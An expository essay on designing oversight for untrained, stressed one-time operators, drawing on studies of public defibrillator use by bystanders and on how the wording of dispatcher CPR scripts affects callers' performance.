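# Designing AI oversight for untrained, stressed, one-time operators

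## What an untrained person is asked to do when a machine needs oversight

Some automated systems depend, at a critical moment, on a person who has never used them before. For example, when a traveller collapses in an airport and does not respond, one passer-by might call the emergency number and start chest compressions while another, who has never used an automated external defibrillator (AED), takes one from its cabinet. The device reads the heart's rhythm and gives a shock only if the rhythm calls for one. Guided by a recorded voice, the second passer-by sticks two pads on the traveller's bare chest, hears that nobody may touch the patient and that a shock is needed, and looks for the button. The American Heart Association's *What is an AED?* (2026) describes roughly this sequence and adds that it requires no medical training and that a child could manage it.

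The stranger is a *one-time operator*, an untrained person who must use a system in a high-stakes moment, usually for the first and only time. So are most people who might be near that cabinet. In *Attitudes to Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation and Defibrillator Use*, an online survey of 2,084 UK adults in 2017, 19.4% had ever trained in using a public defibrillator. A paramedic who uses the same defibrillator is not a one-time operator. Someone who has asked a chatbot for recipes every day for a year becomes one when they ask it about chest pain, because they have never practiced using it in an emergency.

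*Oversight* means noticing what a system is doing, judging whether it is right, deciding whether it should go on, and acting on that decision. Researchers who study AI oversight mostly have trained people or experts in mind. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat oversight as a deliberate activity for which an organisation has to designate and train people. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), the role typically goes to experts in the subject or to people trained in detecting AI failures. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) has a stricter definition, which requires a human overseer to be "systematically prepared" to monitor and intervene. That definition excludes someone who clicks "approve" on every decision without judging any of them, and it also excludes the stranger in the airport.

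The strict usage of "overseer" has some merit, because it stops a manufacturer from counting a frightened bystander as a safeguard. Gaube and colleagues warn of this when they write that badly designed oversight can give people the responsibility for preventing harm without the power to do so. But somebody still has to notice that a relative is holding the patient's hand when the shock is due, whether or not we call that person an overseer. It therefore seems more useful to ask which of the tasks an untrained person can do, taking each in turn.

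### Four tasks: notice, judge, decide, act

The division comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which identifies four functions a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A designer can set each function anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic, so one system may have highly automated analysis but fully manual action. The model describes the work itself, but a person who oversees the work goes through much the same stages, applying them to the machine's behaviour. Gaube and colleagues describe a similar loop for AI systems, in which overseers monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene.

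In the airport, *noticing* means registering that the device is analysing the rhythm, that the instruction has changed from waiting to shocking, and that someone is still touching the patient. Gaube and colleagues count two separate conditions here, that the information is present and that the person picks it out. A loud voice prompt meets the first but may not meet the second in a crowded terminal with people shouting. Training would help by teaching someone which few of the many things happening are worth attention.

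*Judging* covers three questions in this scene. The first, which arises before anyone opens the cabinet, is whether the patient is in cardiac arrest. The American Heart Association cautions that a person in arrest may gasp in a way that looks like breathing, and an untrained person can easily take the gasps as a reason to wait. The second is whether the heart's rhythm calls for a shock. The stranger cannot answer that, and the device is designed so that they don't have to. The third is whether it is safe to give the shock now. The stranger can judge this better than the machine, because the pads pick up the heart's rhythm but reveal little about who is kneeling beside the patient.

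*Deciding* means turning a judgement into a yes or a no. It requires some idea of how bad each mistake would be, which newcomers often get wrong. Many people are afraid of harming the patient. Mary Ann Peberdy, a professor of emergency medicine quoted by the American Heart Association, tells them, "You're not going to make it worse." Someone who has heard that beforehand will decide faster than someone who has to work it out during the emergency. The designer can also make part of the decision in advance, because an instruction to press the button leaves the operator less to decide than a question about whether to proceed.

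*Acting* is pressing the button and then going straight back to chest compressions. It is the easiest of the four to take for granted. On some models the user must first plug the pads' connector into the device, which can delay even a person who has noticed, judged and decided correctly. Acting also includes stopping the machine. If the device waits for a button press, the stranger can stop the shock by doing nothing, but many other systems are harder to stop.

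One person will therefore find some of the four tasks harder than others. The stranger can see the room and press a button, but cannot check the analysis. A bare yes-or-no question hides this difference, because answering it properly requires all four tasks, including any for which the person has no evidence. Parasuraman and colleagues proposed that designers choose the level of automation for each function chiefly by how it affects human performance, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of errors. For a one-time operator, that means performance on a first attempt.

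### What a pilot or a dispatcher has and a bystander lacks

When a machine does most of a job, the part left to a person tends to be rare and difficult. The usual response is to prepare that person more thoroughly. The Federal Aviation Administration's *§ 121.441 Proficiency checks* allows US airlines to use only captains who have passed a proficiency check within the past twelve months and, within the past six, either another check or a simulator course. The newer wording in LegalFix's *§ 121.441* requires that, since March 2019, the yearly check be in the type of aircraft the captain will fly. In Flying's *Salt Lake CQ, and Skiing Too*, an airline captain describes spending two days in a simulator every six months. A captain also has a second pilot in the next seat.

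Emergency dispatchers, who coach callers through chest compressions by telephone, get much less classroom time than that. The American Heart Association's *Telecommunicator CPR Recommendations and Performance Measures* calls for three to four hours of initial training and two to three hours a year afterwards. The supervision dispatchers get on the job probably matters as much. A medical director issues the protocols. A reviewer is supposed to audit every call in which someone attempted resuscitation, record the delays and the reasons for them, and give the dispatcher individual feedback, so that a dispatcher who misses a cardiac arrest can learn why and do better on the next call.

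The stranger in the airport has had no course or drill, and may never get feedback, because the ambulance leaves and the stranger may not find out whether the traveller lived. Even a stranger who does find out will probably never have a second occasion to use that knowledge. Only the manufacturer, the ambulance service and the regulator can learn from the case, because they see many like it. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which developers and others watch many cases and change the system. A one-time operator can contribute only to real-time oversight, because one person cannot tell from a single use that, for example, a voice prompt confuses one stranger in five.

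Of the remedies an untrained operator lacks, a designer can partly restore only one, the help of a colleague. A caller with a phone on speaker can get a few minutes of guidance from a dispatcher who has the training and practice the caller lacks. The dispatcher still depends on the caller to describe what is happening and carry out the instructions.

Training the public is surely worthwhile, but a manufacturer cannot rely on it because nobody chooses who will be nearby when a heart stops. The US Food and Drug Administration's *How AEDs in Public Places Can Restart Hearts* says AEDs are not difficult to use but still highly recommends training. In the UK survey, people with defibrillator training had 2.61 times the odds of saying they would be likely to use one. However, the survey measured what people said they would do, and those who sign up for courses may have been more willing from the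 start.

### Three ways a human check can fail

A person who checks a machine may let a wrong action through, block a right one, fail to carry out a right one, or give the correct answer too late.

All three can happen at the airport. The stranger may press the button while the relative is still holding the patient's hand, leave the box shut for fear of doing damage, or do everything properly but only after studying the diagram for several minutes. According to the FDA, the probability of survival falls by 7% to 10% for every minute that the dangerous rhythm lasts. The American Heart Association reports that about one in eight people whose hearts stop in public receive a shock from a bystander. In many cases there will have been no device within reach or no rhythm that a shock could correct, so the figure doesn't measure hesitation, but it does suggest that inaction deserves at least as much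 of a designer's attention as misuse.

More human control is not in itself an improvement, because measures against one failure often make another more likely. A second question ("Are you sure?") may catch some wrong actions, but it also delays every right one and gives a nervous person another chance to back out. Whether to add it depends on the harm at stake. In a cardiac arrest, delay is very dangerous. With a bank transfer, a mistake may be irreversible, while waiting ten minutes usually does no harm.

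Two rates from medical testing help distinguish the first two failures. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that a detector flags, and *specificity* is the share of non-cases that it leaves alone. Suppose a fraud detector screens 1,000 payments, of which 20 are fraudulent. With a sensitivity of 90%, it flags 18 of the 20 and misses 2. With a specificity of 95%, it also flags 49 of the 980 honest payments. The user then sees 67 warnings, and nearly three in four are false, even though both rates sound high, because honest payments far outnumber fraudulent ones.

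The same two rates, sensitivity and specificity, can describe a human overseer. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer gathers cues until there is enough evidence to step in. Sensitivity is the share of the machine's wrong actions that the person stops, and specificity is the share of its right actions that the person allows. A user who approves everything has a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero, and a user who refuses everything has the reverse. Urging people to be more careful mostly makes them refuse more often, so they catch more errors but also block more good actions. To improve both rates at once, a person needs better cues or more skill in reading them, and the designer can give a one-time operator only better cues. Neither rate includes response time, so anyone testing a human check has to measure it separately.

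*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine instead of checking for oneself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of it in people using current AI tools as well as older automation. Skitka's *Automation*, a report on experiments for NASA, divides it into commission errors, in which a person follows a machine's directive without verifying it or against other evidence, and omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it. To separate omission errors from ordinary inattention, Skitka gave students a simulated flight task, some with an automated monitor that stayed silent about six events and some with no monitor. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, and those without it missed 0.18. The students could have checked accurate gauges, but a bystander using a defibrillator has no other way to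 check its reading of the heart rhythm. The bystander has to trust the reading, and the manufacturer is entirely responsible for its accuracy.

Parasuraman and Riley call this kind of overreliance misuse of automation. They distinguish it from disuse, the neglect of automation that would have helped. A stranger who leaves a working defibrillator in its cabinet is an example of disuse.

*Habituation* is the loss of attention to a warning or question that has come up many times. It can affect even first-time users, because a first session can contain dozens of identical questions, and a new user may already be in the habit of clicking through similar boxes in other programs.

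A *no-response default* is what a system does if the user does not answer. It may go ahead, stop, keep waiting or call somebody else. The designer has to choose among these without knowing whether the user consents, is confused or is unconscious. A defibrillator that waits for a button press defaults to giving no shock if the bystander using it freezes.

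## Public defibrillators: the machine judges and the bystander acts

An AED analyzes the heart's rhythm by itself and leaves nearly all the physical work to a bystander. Researchers have tested this arrangement with several hundred untrained people using manikins, and have reviewed thousands of rhythm analyses that AEDs recorded in real emergencies. The AED is probably the best-documented case of a machine that depends on one-time operators.

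### From the cabinet to the shock

Smyth, van Goor and colleagues (2025), in *European Resuscitation Council Guidelines 2025 Adult Basic Life Support*, give the sequence for members of the public. Divided between device and person, it looks like this:

| Step | Device | Bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Before opening | Nothing | Judges that the person is unresponsive and not breathing normally, and fetches the AED |
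| Power on | On some models, starts when the lid opens | Opens the lid, or finds and presses the power button |
| Pads | Gives instructions by voice and picture, and checks for an electrical connection | Bares the chest, peels the pads off their liner and sticks them in the right places |
| Rhythm analysis | Determines whether to advise a shock | Keeps everyone's hands off the patient |
| Charging and warning | Charges if the rhythm calls for a shock, and warns people to stand clear | Checks that nobody is touching the patient |
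| Shock | Fully automatic: gives the shock. Semi-automatic: waits | Semi-automatic: presses the button |
| Afterwards | Prompts for chest compressions, then analyses again after a set interval | Restarts compressions at once |

The device checks for two rhythms that a shock can stop, giving the normal beat a chance to return. In ventricular fibrillation, the heart's lower chambers quiver instead of beating, and in rapid ventricular tachycardia they beat too fast to pump properly. For any other rhythm, including a flat line, the voice announces that no shock is advised and the bystander goes back to compressions.

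These steps happen quickly. Beckers, Fries and colleagues (2005), in *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*, used a training device that took 10 seconds to complete its analysis. In semi-automatic mode, it was ready to shock 18 seconds after the analysis began, and an alarm then sounded until someone pressed the button. In fully automatic mode, it delivered the shock after 21 seconds.

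The bystander can withhold a shock but cannot order one that the device has not advised. The shock button on a public AED works only after the analysis has found one of the two rhythms. This makes it reasonable for Smyth and colleagues to say that anyone can use an AED. Someone who mistakes a faint for a cardiac arrest and attaches the pads will, barring a rare error, hear that no shock is needed. However, nobody at the scene, not even a cardiologist, can overrule the device when it misses a fibrillation.

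### How accurate the advice is

*Clinical performance of AED shock advisory system* (Didon, Jekova and colleagues, 2024) compared the advice of AEDs with the readings of emergency physicians. The data came from the DEFI 2022 study and covered 285 patients treated by the Paris Fire Brigade. The devices advised a shock in 657 of 692 analyses of ventricular fibrillation, a sensitivity of 94.9%. Specificity ranged from 99.3% to 100%, depending on the kind of rhythm. In total, the devices wrongly advised a shock in 10 of 1,720 analyses of rhythms that needed none.

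These AEDs had a newer feature that also analyses the rhythm during chest compressions, which disturb the signal. All 35 missed fibrillations came from analyses that began during compressions. The ordinary analysis, done while no one touches the patient, detected all 283 fibrillations.

Under the performance goals that Didon and colleagues used, an AED should detect more than 90% of ventricular fibrillation and withhold a shock for more than 99% of normal rhythms. The stricter goal for normal rhythms seems right, because strangers will sometimes attach the device to people whose hearts are beating.

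A bystander would probably get slightly worse results than the Paris study reported. Its operators were professional firefighters, and although the algorithm is the same for a bystander, the signal it receives may be poorer. The study also left out patients on whom someone had already used an on-site AED, and every patient included had a shockable rhythm at the first analysis. Some of the authors worked for the manufacturer. Children's rhythms are also somewhat harder to classify. Menant, Lavignasse and colleagues (2025), in *Automated external defibrillator*, found a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 99.8% in patients under 18, again with the Paris firefighters as operators.

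When something goes wrong, the usual result is that a patient doesn't get a shock they need. *Performance and error analysis of automated external defibrillator use*, an older field study, reported 132 errors in 3,448 rhythms. In 130 of them, a patient who needed a shock did not get one, and in the other two, a patient received a shock they should not have had. *Atrial fibrillation mimicking ventricular fibrillation confuses an automated external defibrillator* (2018) describes a wrong shock given to a 47-year-old man in cardiac arrest. The AED had misread electrical activity from the upper chambers of his heart as ventricular fibrillation. No untrained person could have caught that error, whether or not they had to press a button to deliver the shock.

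### What untrained people manage on a manikin

Most untrained people who have an AED in front of them can give a shock. Beckers and colleagues tested 236 medical students in their first two weeks of university, telling them only that the patient was unconscious, not breathing and without circulation, and that the device might help. All but 10 of the students gave a shock, taking 81 seconds on average. The sample was favourable, since the students were young and about one in eight had already trained as a nurse, paramedic or emergency technician.

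*Effects of AED device features on performance by untrained laypersons* (2009) reports a randomized trial in which 120 volunteers without AED training each used one of six models. Of these, 109 gave a shock, with a median time of 79 seconds. Eight of the 11 who failed never switched the device on. The median time to power on was 12 seconds for models that start when the lid opens, 17 seconds for those with a pull handle, and 37 seconds for those with a push button, which the user has to find. If each minute of delay lowers the chance of survival by 7% to 10%, the 25 extra seconds with a button instead of a lid lower it by about 3% to 4%.

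The choice of defibrillator model can determine whether the patient gets a shock. In *Automated External Defibrillator Use by Untrained Bystanders*, Andre, Jorgenson and colleagues (2004) recruited 64 people aged 35 to 55 who had no experience of AEDs. Each entered a room where a manikin in a shirt and zipped jacket lay on the floor near one of four AED models. Everyone with a Philips or Medtronic device gave a shock, excluding four trials spoiled by the test setup. Only 12 of 16 people gave a shock with the Cardiac Science device, and 7 of 16 with the Zoll.

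Most of the problems involved the pads. Five Zoll users stuck them on top of the manikin's clothes. Three Cardiac Science users never opened the packet, and four left the plastic liner on one or both pads. The liner had small holes, so in three cases the device detected skin through them and advised a shock. Andre and colleagues counted these as shocks delivered, although they thought the liner would have severely reduced the energy reaching the patient. An AED's check for an electrical connection is thus much weaker than its check of the rhythm, and the bystander remains almost entirely responsible for attaching the pads properly.

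The Medtronic would have ranked first in the study on time to shock alone, with a median of 93 seconds, but it had the worst pad placement. Nine of its 16 users put the pads too close together or on the same side of the chest, where less of the current may pass through the heart.

Andre and colleagues traced most of the differences to five design faults:

- a device that the user had to switch on
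- sparse instructions
- parts that came loose
- pictures that showed only one pad
- no explicit guidance through pad placement

Philips, whose device did best overall, paid for the study and employed three of its five authors, so the ranking calls for caution. However, the 2009 trial supports the point about guidance. In that trial, 97% of users placed the pads adequately with detailed spoken instructions, compared with 68% with briefer ones. The volunteers rated all six models easy to use, so a manufacturer relying on users' opinions would have missed these differences.

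### Why one study found that only 15% succeed

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2020) came to a much gloomier conclusion in *The general public's ability to operate automated external defibrillator*. Of the 94 untrained adults aged 18 to 65 they tested in China, only 14 (14.9%) defibrillated successfully, although all 94 switched the device on and pressed the shock button.

Much of the gap comes from how each study defined success. Dong and colleagues required eight correct steps, including fully baring the chest, standing clear during both the analysis and the shock, and placing both pads within 5 cm of the recommended positions. Only 17 people met the 5 cm requirement. Beckers and colleagues accepted a pad that covered half of a fairly large target area, and the 91% in the 2009 trial includes any shock, wherever the pads were. Even Andre's Philips users had a median error of 4.5 to 4.8 cm, so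 many of them would have failed Dong's test too.

The 5 cm limit probably does not separate useful shocks from useless ones. Andre and colleagues thought some displacement might not matter clinically if the current still took a suitable path through the heart. But strict scoring does not explain all the failures. In Dong's study, 28 of the 94 never got both pads onto the chest, which would be a failure under any definition. They all still pressed the shock button, which suggests that the training device moved on to the shock prompt regardless. A real AED would normally have stayed on the pad step and repeated its instructions, which might have rescued some of these attempts and ended others.

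The equipment and the participants' ages probably account for much of the rest. The device came in a zipped case with an unplugged set of pads in a separate pouch. Of the participants aged 18 to 24, 31 of 32 attached both pads, but only nine of the 28 aged 55 to 65 did. Beckers's students were 21 on average. Older people are more likely to see someone's heart stop, often their husband's or wife's, so results from students overstate how well the people who most often need to use an AED will do.

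Fifteen minutes of training raised the success rate in Dong's study to 70.2%. Three months later it had dropped to 50.0%, and to 26.1% in the oldest group.

### The child setting

Public AEDs normally give an adult dose. For a child under eight, the user should select a lower dose, and how to do this varies by model. Unlike reading the heart rhythm, this choice suits a bystander, because anyone can see that the patient is a small child.

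In *Impact of different methods to activate the pediatric mode*, Hansen, Løfgren and colleagues (2022) tested whether people activate an AED's paediatric mode. Their 90 participants were mostly Danish teachers and student teachers, and the great majority had taken a CPR course. The researchers told each participant that a child had collapsed and that they should preferably use the AED in paediatric mode, then gave them one of three AED models and a manikin slightly bigger than a one-year-old.

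One model required the user to swap the adult pads for child pads. None of its 30 users did so, even though the researchers had left the child pads in view. Another had a special key on the front, which two of 30 people used. The third had a button for switching between adult and child, which 18 people pressed, or 64% of those with usable recordings. Nearly everyone gave a shock, so most participants gave an infant an adult dose, probably without realising it.

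People using an AED for the first time mostly follow its voice prompts and pictures. Neither explained the blue button for children, and even a direct instruction beforehand did not make up for that. Hansen and colleagues suggest adding a prompt such as "child under 8 years, push the blue button". This might add very little time, since the people who pressed the button gave their first shock after a median of 102 seconds, compared with 101 for everyone using that model.

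The pad pictures caused a similar problem. Most participants copied the adult positions they showed, and in 65 of 76 cases the pads overlapped on the small chest. Overlapping pads can prevent the device from reading the rhythm and waste much of the shock.

### Errors in real emergencies

In *Automated external defibrillator and operator performance in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, Zijlstra, Bekkers and colleagues (2017) examined 1,114 recordings from AEDs used between 2012 and 2014. The devices advised a shock 1,091 times, and 44 of those times (4%) the advice was wrong. They attributed 28 of these errors to the way the operator used the AED and 15 to the AED itself, and could not classify one. The consequences seem to have been mild, as only two of the wrongly advised shocks changed the patient's rhythm.

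Another 59 times (5%), the device advised a shock and the patient did not get it:

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| The operator failed to deliver the shock | 33 |
| Someone removed the AED | 17 |
| The operator pressed the "off" button | 8 |
| Other | 1 |

Some of the removals may have been sensible, for example if an ambulance crew had arrived with its own equipment. The 33 undelivered shocks and the eight presses of the wrong button are harder to excuse.

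Most of the operators were probably familiar with the device. *The contribution of lay rescuers in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (Zijlstra, 2018), a doctoral thesis that covers the same research, describes a Dutch system that texts trained volunteers and directs them to the patient with an AED. AED use almost tripled after the system was introduced. *New technologies and decision making in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest* (de Graaf, 2021), a later thesis from the same Amsterdam group, deals with AED use by police officers, firefighters and citizen responders. If people like these fail to deliver about one in 20 advised shocks, a frightened passer-by presumably fails more often.

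Andre and colleagues cite some encouraging evidence from a two-year study of Chicago's airports, where people with no duty to act and no training in AED use saved most of the patients who survived.

### Semi-automatic or fully automatic

The 33 undelivered shocks are the best argument for a fully automatic AED, which gives the shock without waiting for anyone. Beckers and colleagues also argue for it, because it spares a layperson a decision in an unfamiliar and stressful situation.

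Zijlstra and colleagues suggest that fully automatic devices may prevent the majority of AED errors, but their own counts seem to support a more modest claim. They attribute 72% of all errors to the operator or the circumstances, which works out at 93 errors. These were 59 missing shocks, 28 cases of wrong shock advice and six cases in which the device wrongly advised against a shock. A fully automatic AED would have given 33 of the missing shocks. It would not have stopped anyone from removing the device or switching it off. It would also not have corrected the wrong readings, and after wrong shock advice it would have delivered the shock without a button press.

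Hardly anyone hesitates to press the shock button on a manikin. All of Dong's participants pressed it, and the few who performed every step correctly before training took about four seconds to do so. People do hesitate with real patients, though the reason may not be reluctance.

The usual argument for keeping the button is safety. St John Ambulance's *Semi vs fully automatic Defibrillator*, a guide for buyers, says trained responders value pressing the button themselves because they can first check that nobody is touching the patient. But it recommends fully automatic models for public areas.

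Hosmans, Maquoi and colleagues (2008), in *Safety of fully automatic external defibrillation*, tested whether the shock button protects anyone when the user is untrained. They randomly assigned 176 laypeople to a fully automatic AED or a semi-automatic one with a button, and had a bystander touch the manikin's upper arm. In the 150 attempts they could analyse, rescuer and bystander were both clear of the manikin at the moment of the shock 34% of the time with the automatic device and 18% of the time with the semi-automatic one. They suggest this may be because the automatic device gave additional instructions and because people using the semi-automatic one interacted less with the bystander. Having to press the button may have distracted users from checking that everyone was clear, which the button is meant to make them do.

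Both percentages are poor, but injuries seem to be rare. *Is external defibrillation an electric threat for bystanders?* (2009), a review of electric shocks to people other than the patient, found 29 adverse events in the medical literature. Smyth and colleagues rate the risk to rescuers from an accidental shock as low.

A more practical objection to the fully automatic device is that people expect a button. Three of Beckers's students looked for one and switched the device off by mistake. They did this in their second test, a week after the first and after a 15-minute lecture on defibrillation. The lecture covered AEDs in general, not the model they were using, which may have strengthened the expectation. Students with the automatic device were also about eight seconds slower in the first test. A programmed delay accounts for three of those seconds, and the other five are unexplained.

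For a public cabinet, the fully automatic device seems the better choice, provided its voice prompts make clear that it will give the shock by itself and that there is nothing to press. However, the comparison used manikins, and the value of a shock button in practice depends on how often people would use it to prevent a bad shock and how often they would fail to give a needed one.

### Before anyone opens the lid

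Each of the manikin studies began with an AED within reach and a participant who knew that someone needed help. Few real cardiac arrests begin that way. *Early Defibrillation*, a summary from CARES, a US registry of cardiac arrests outside hospital, shows that a bystander applied an AED in 13.9% of arrests in public places in 2025, up from 11.7% in 2023. That is about one in seven, whereas about nine in ten untrained people in the 2009 trial gave a shock.

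Of the patients defibrillated before reaching hospital in 2025, 5.8% received the first shock from a bystander, 26.2% from a first responder and 68.0% from an ambulance crew. Among patients with a shockable rhythm, 47% survived to hospital discharge when a bystander gave the first shock, compared with 28% when a first responder did and 27% when an ambulance crew did. CARES did not adjust these figures for differences between patients. People who collapse in front of others in a busy place probably have better odds to begin with, so the earlier shock is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

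This is partly because no AED is available or the ambulance arrives quickly, but people also hold back. Harvard Health's *Let's put the "public" in public defibrillation* describes a survey in which Dutch researchers asked 1,000 adults at Amsterdam's central station whether they would use a nearby defibrillator on someone who had collapsed. More than half said no. Women in cardiac arrest are less likely than men to receive defibrillation from bystanders, and Smyth and colleagues think this may come from unease about baring and touching a woman's chest and fear of being accused of assault.

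Other bystanders do not realise that the heart has stopped because the person is still gasping, which happens in 30% to 60% of cardiac arrests, according to Smyth and colleagues. The 2025 European guidelines therefore require less of the bystander than the previous edition did. Anyone who finds an unresponsive person should now call the emergency number straight away and assess the breathing while waiting for an answer. The dispatcher can then help them judge whether the breathing is normal.

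The guidelines also recommend clear signs saying that anyone can use an AED without training, and registration of every public device so that dispatchers can direct callers to it. Cabinets should be unlocked. Owners lock them for fear of theft and vandalism, but the rate of loss and damage was below 2% in the studies that Smyth and colleagues cite. In two simulations, locks and other security measures significantly slowed people. In a survey of first responders, half of the injuries from getting to an AED came from trying to break the glass.

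## Spoken CPR instructions: how wording and length change what people do

When a caller reports that someone has collapsed, the dispatcher asks a few questions. If the answers suggest that the person's heart has stopped, the dispatcher teaches the caller chest compressions over the phone and coaches them until a crew arrives. This is called *telephone CPR*. The Safar Center's *ChatCPR, A Readily Deployable AI-Enabled CPR Instructor* dates its use on the US 911 line to 1981.

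Dispatchers teach callers CPR by telephone during the emergency. They usually cannot see the caller, the caller cannot practise first, and nobody presses on the patient's chest during the explanation. They also cannot make up for a clumsy sentence by demonstrating, as a classroom instructor can.

Spoken instructions still work better than none. *Interventions to improve the quality of bystander cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Chen, Ko and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 42 studies, nearly all on manikins. In a 1989 study by Kellermann and colleagues, untrained volunteers with a dispatcher on the line pressed deeper than trained volunteers without one (18 mm against 12 mm, both far short of today's target of 50 to 60 mm), but they took about four minutes to begin, compared with just over one minute for the trained volunteers. In a 2016 trial by Spelten and colleagues, people with a dispatcher began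 after 55 seconds and gave 512 compressions in total, while people with no instructions began after 25 seconds and gave 294. Because instructions delay the start but can more than make up for it later, a script has to be judged on both how soon people begin and how well they perform CPR afterwards.

### What the dispatcher's script has to do

The dispatcher first has to recognise the arrest from the caller's description. Scripts typically ask whether the patient is awake and whether they are breathing normally. The breathing question causes more trouble because some patients gasp. ILCOR's *BLS 2102 Optimization of DA recognition ScR 2024 data tables* (2024), from the international committee that reviews resuscitation research, includes a study in which call-takers did not interpret answers such as "yes breathing, but gasping" as a sign of cardiac arrest, and the response came late. Up to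 a quarter of arrests outside hospital go unrecognised in the first call, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*.

Next the dispatcher gets people into position, with the patient flat on their back, the caller kneeling beside the chest, and the phone on speaker to free both hands. The dispatcher then explains where to put the hands and how hard and fast to press. Many scripts now leave out mouth-to-mouth breaths. In a 2003 trial by Woollard and colleagues, also in the review, callers who heard only about compressions started after 184 seconds and gave a median of 461 compressions, while those who also had to learn breaths started after 245 seconds and gave 186.

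*A mixed methods analysis of caller emergency medical dispatcher communication*, a study of real 911 calls, suggests that dispatchers help callers start CPR by introducing it with directive language and specific instructions. However, recordings alone cannot show that the wording made the difference, because a dispatcher may well speak more firmly to a caller who already sounds willing.

The last part of the script, keeping the caller going, lasts longest. The dispatcher counts aloud, corrects and encourages until the crew takes over.

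### One question, before and after

In *Potential to enhance telephone cardiopulmonary resuscitation with improved instructions*, Hölzing, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2023) changed one line in a script that 39 German dispatch centres use. They had laypeople with no resuscitation training in at least five years call a simulated dispatcher about a manikin.

| | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Is he/she breathing normally?" | "When you tilt the head backward, does the chest rise and fall?" |
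| Checked the breathing at all | 9 of 14 | 25 of 27 |
| Tilted the head back | 0 of 14 | 19 of 27 |
| Average time spent checking | 1 second | 4 seconds |

The original question requires a judgment, which callers can make after only a glance. To judge correctly, they also need to know what normal breathing looks like in an unconscious person. With the new question, callers are told what movement to make and what to look at, and they report what they see. The new question is twice as long, but callers who heard it did not start compressions any later (80 seconds into the call, compared with 95 for the original). Hölzing and colleagues think callers may have understood it faster.

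The study was not randomized. The first 20 participants got the old wording and the next 28 got the new one, so a dispatcher who improved with practice could account for some of the difference. But practice is unlikely to explain why nobody in the first group tilted the head and most of the second group did. The study does not show whether the new question produces more correct answers, because everyone on the call knew to expect a cardiac arrest, and a manikin that lies still is much easier to judge than a person who gasps every ten seconds.

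Callers also tended to skip steps that the script left out. The script had no instruction to kneel at a right angle to the patient, and about one in five callers did not kneel that way.

### Rewriting the whole script

*Cognitive load theory* starts from the fact that people can hold only a little in mind at once. They use some of that capacity to do the task and some to work out what the instructions mean. The writer of the instructions can reduce only the second part, and a frightened beginner has little capacity to spare.

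Tippayanate, Phonkanya and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing cognitive load in dispatcher-assisted CPR*, used this theory to shorten Thailand's national dispatcher script from 21 steps to 16. They limited each prompt to one action, stressed the key words, cut explanations and added encouragement ("You can save this life—start now!"). They then randomly assigned 42 university students without CPR training to the two scripts, 21 to each, and had each student make one simulated call.

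| | Standard script | Short script |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to recognise the arrest | 74 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Recognised it within 60 seconds | 10 of 21 | 19 of 21 |
| Median time to first compression | 260 seconds | 188 seconds |
| Mental effort, as rated by the student (1 to 9) | 6 | 4 |
| Compressions too shallow | 21 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Compressions too slow or too fast | 19 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
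| Chest not fully released between compressions | 17 of 21 | 12 of 21 |

The differences in recognition time and mental effort were statistically significant. Students who heard the simpler script started compressions 72 seconds sooner, which would matter a great deal if the difference were real, but with so few students it could be chance. So could the difference in releasing the chest. Both groups did compressions about equally badly, and nobody pressed 5 cm deep.

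Because the assignment was random, the faster recognition can be attributed to the new script, but it is harder to tell which part of the script caused it. Tippayanate and colleagues simplified the language and also removed the step in which the dispatcher verifies the address, because the simulation was only about CPR. A real dispatcher can't skip that step unless the system already has a reliable location, so some of the 22 seconds saved may be lost in real calls.

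In two older American trials reviewed by Chen and colleagues, people given shorter scripts started compressions sooner but placed their hands correctly less often. With the simplified script in Dias and colleagues (2007), the first compression came at 61 seconds instead of 79, and the share of compressions at the correct depth rose from 3% to 31%, but the share with correct hand position fell from 84% to 35%. In Painter and colleagues (2014), compressions started 24 seconds earlier, and correct hand position fell from 86% to 63%. The deleted words had probably helped people find the right spot.

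Better wording can improve hand placement without making the instructions much longer. When Birkenes and colleagues (2013) described the hand position using the patient's arm and nipple line, none of 18 people put their hands on the abdomen, compared with 28% of those given the standard wording.

### Why "five centimetres" is a poor instruction

To follow an instruction to press down 5 cm, a caller has to picture that length, turn it into a depth, and find the force that moves a chest that far. *Cognitive limitations in depth estimation for dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested these abilities in 100 adults in Seoul with no CPR training in the past two years.

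The participants first drew a line they thought was 50 mm long. The average was 46.5 mm, but individual guesses varied so widely that only 25% fell between 45 and 55 mm. They then pressed down a plate with almost no resistance, and 26% stopped within that range. Finally, they gave a manikin five compressions. The average depth was 44.5 mm, and 35% were within range. People who drew the line too short did not reliably press too lightly, so the errors seem to arise separately at each stage.

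Kim and colleagues then showed everyone a printed 50 mm line and asked them to try again while looking at it. The average compression depth went from 44.5 to 44.7 mm, so misjudging the length of 5 cm was apparently not the main problem. Five compressions are too few to show how people adjust or tire, but a spoken number would have to work within the first few.

The usual alternative to specifying a depth is to ask for effort. In a trial of 332 people by Mirza and colleagues (2008), "push as hard as you can" produced an average depth of 36 mm, and 32% of compressions reached the correct depth. "Push down firmly 2 inches" produced an average of 30 mm, and only 1% reached the correct depth. Rodriguez and colleagues (2014) compared similar wordings for CPR on children and also got deeper compressions from "as hard as you can", 43 mm against 36 mm. But only 53% of the people who heard that wording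 let the chest come all the way back up, compared with 75% of those who heard the measurement. The heart refills while the chest rises, so incomplete release makes CPR less effective, though probably by less than pressing too lightly does.

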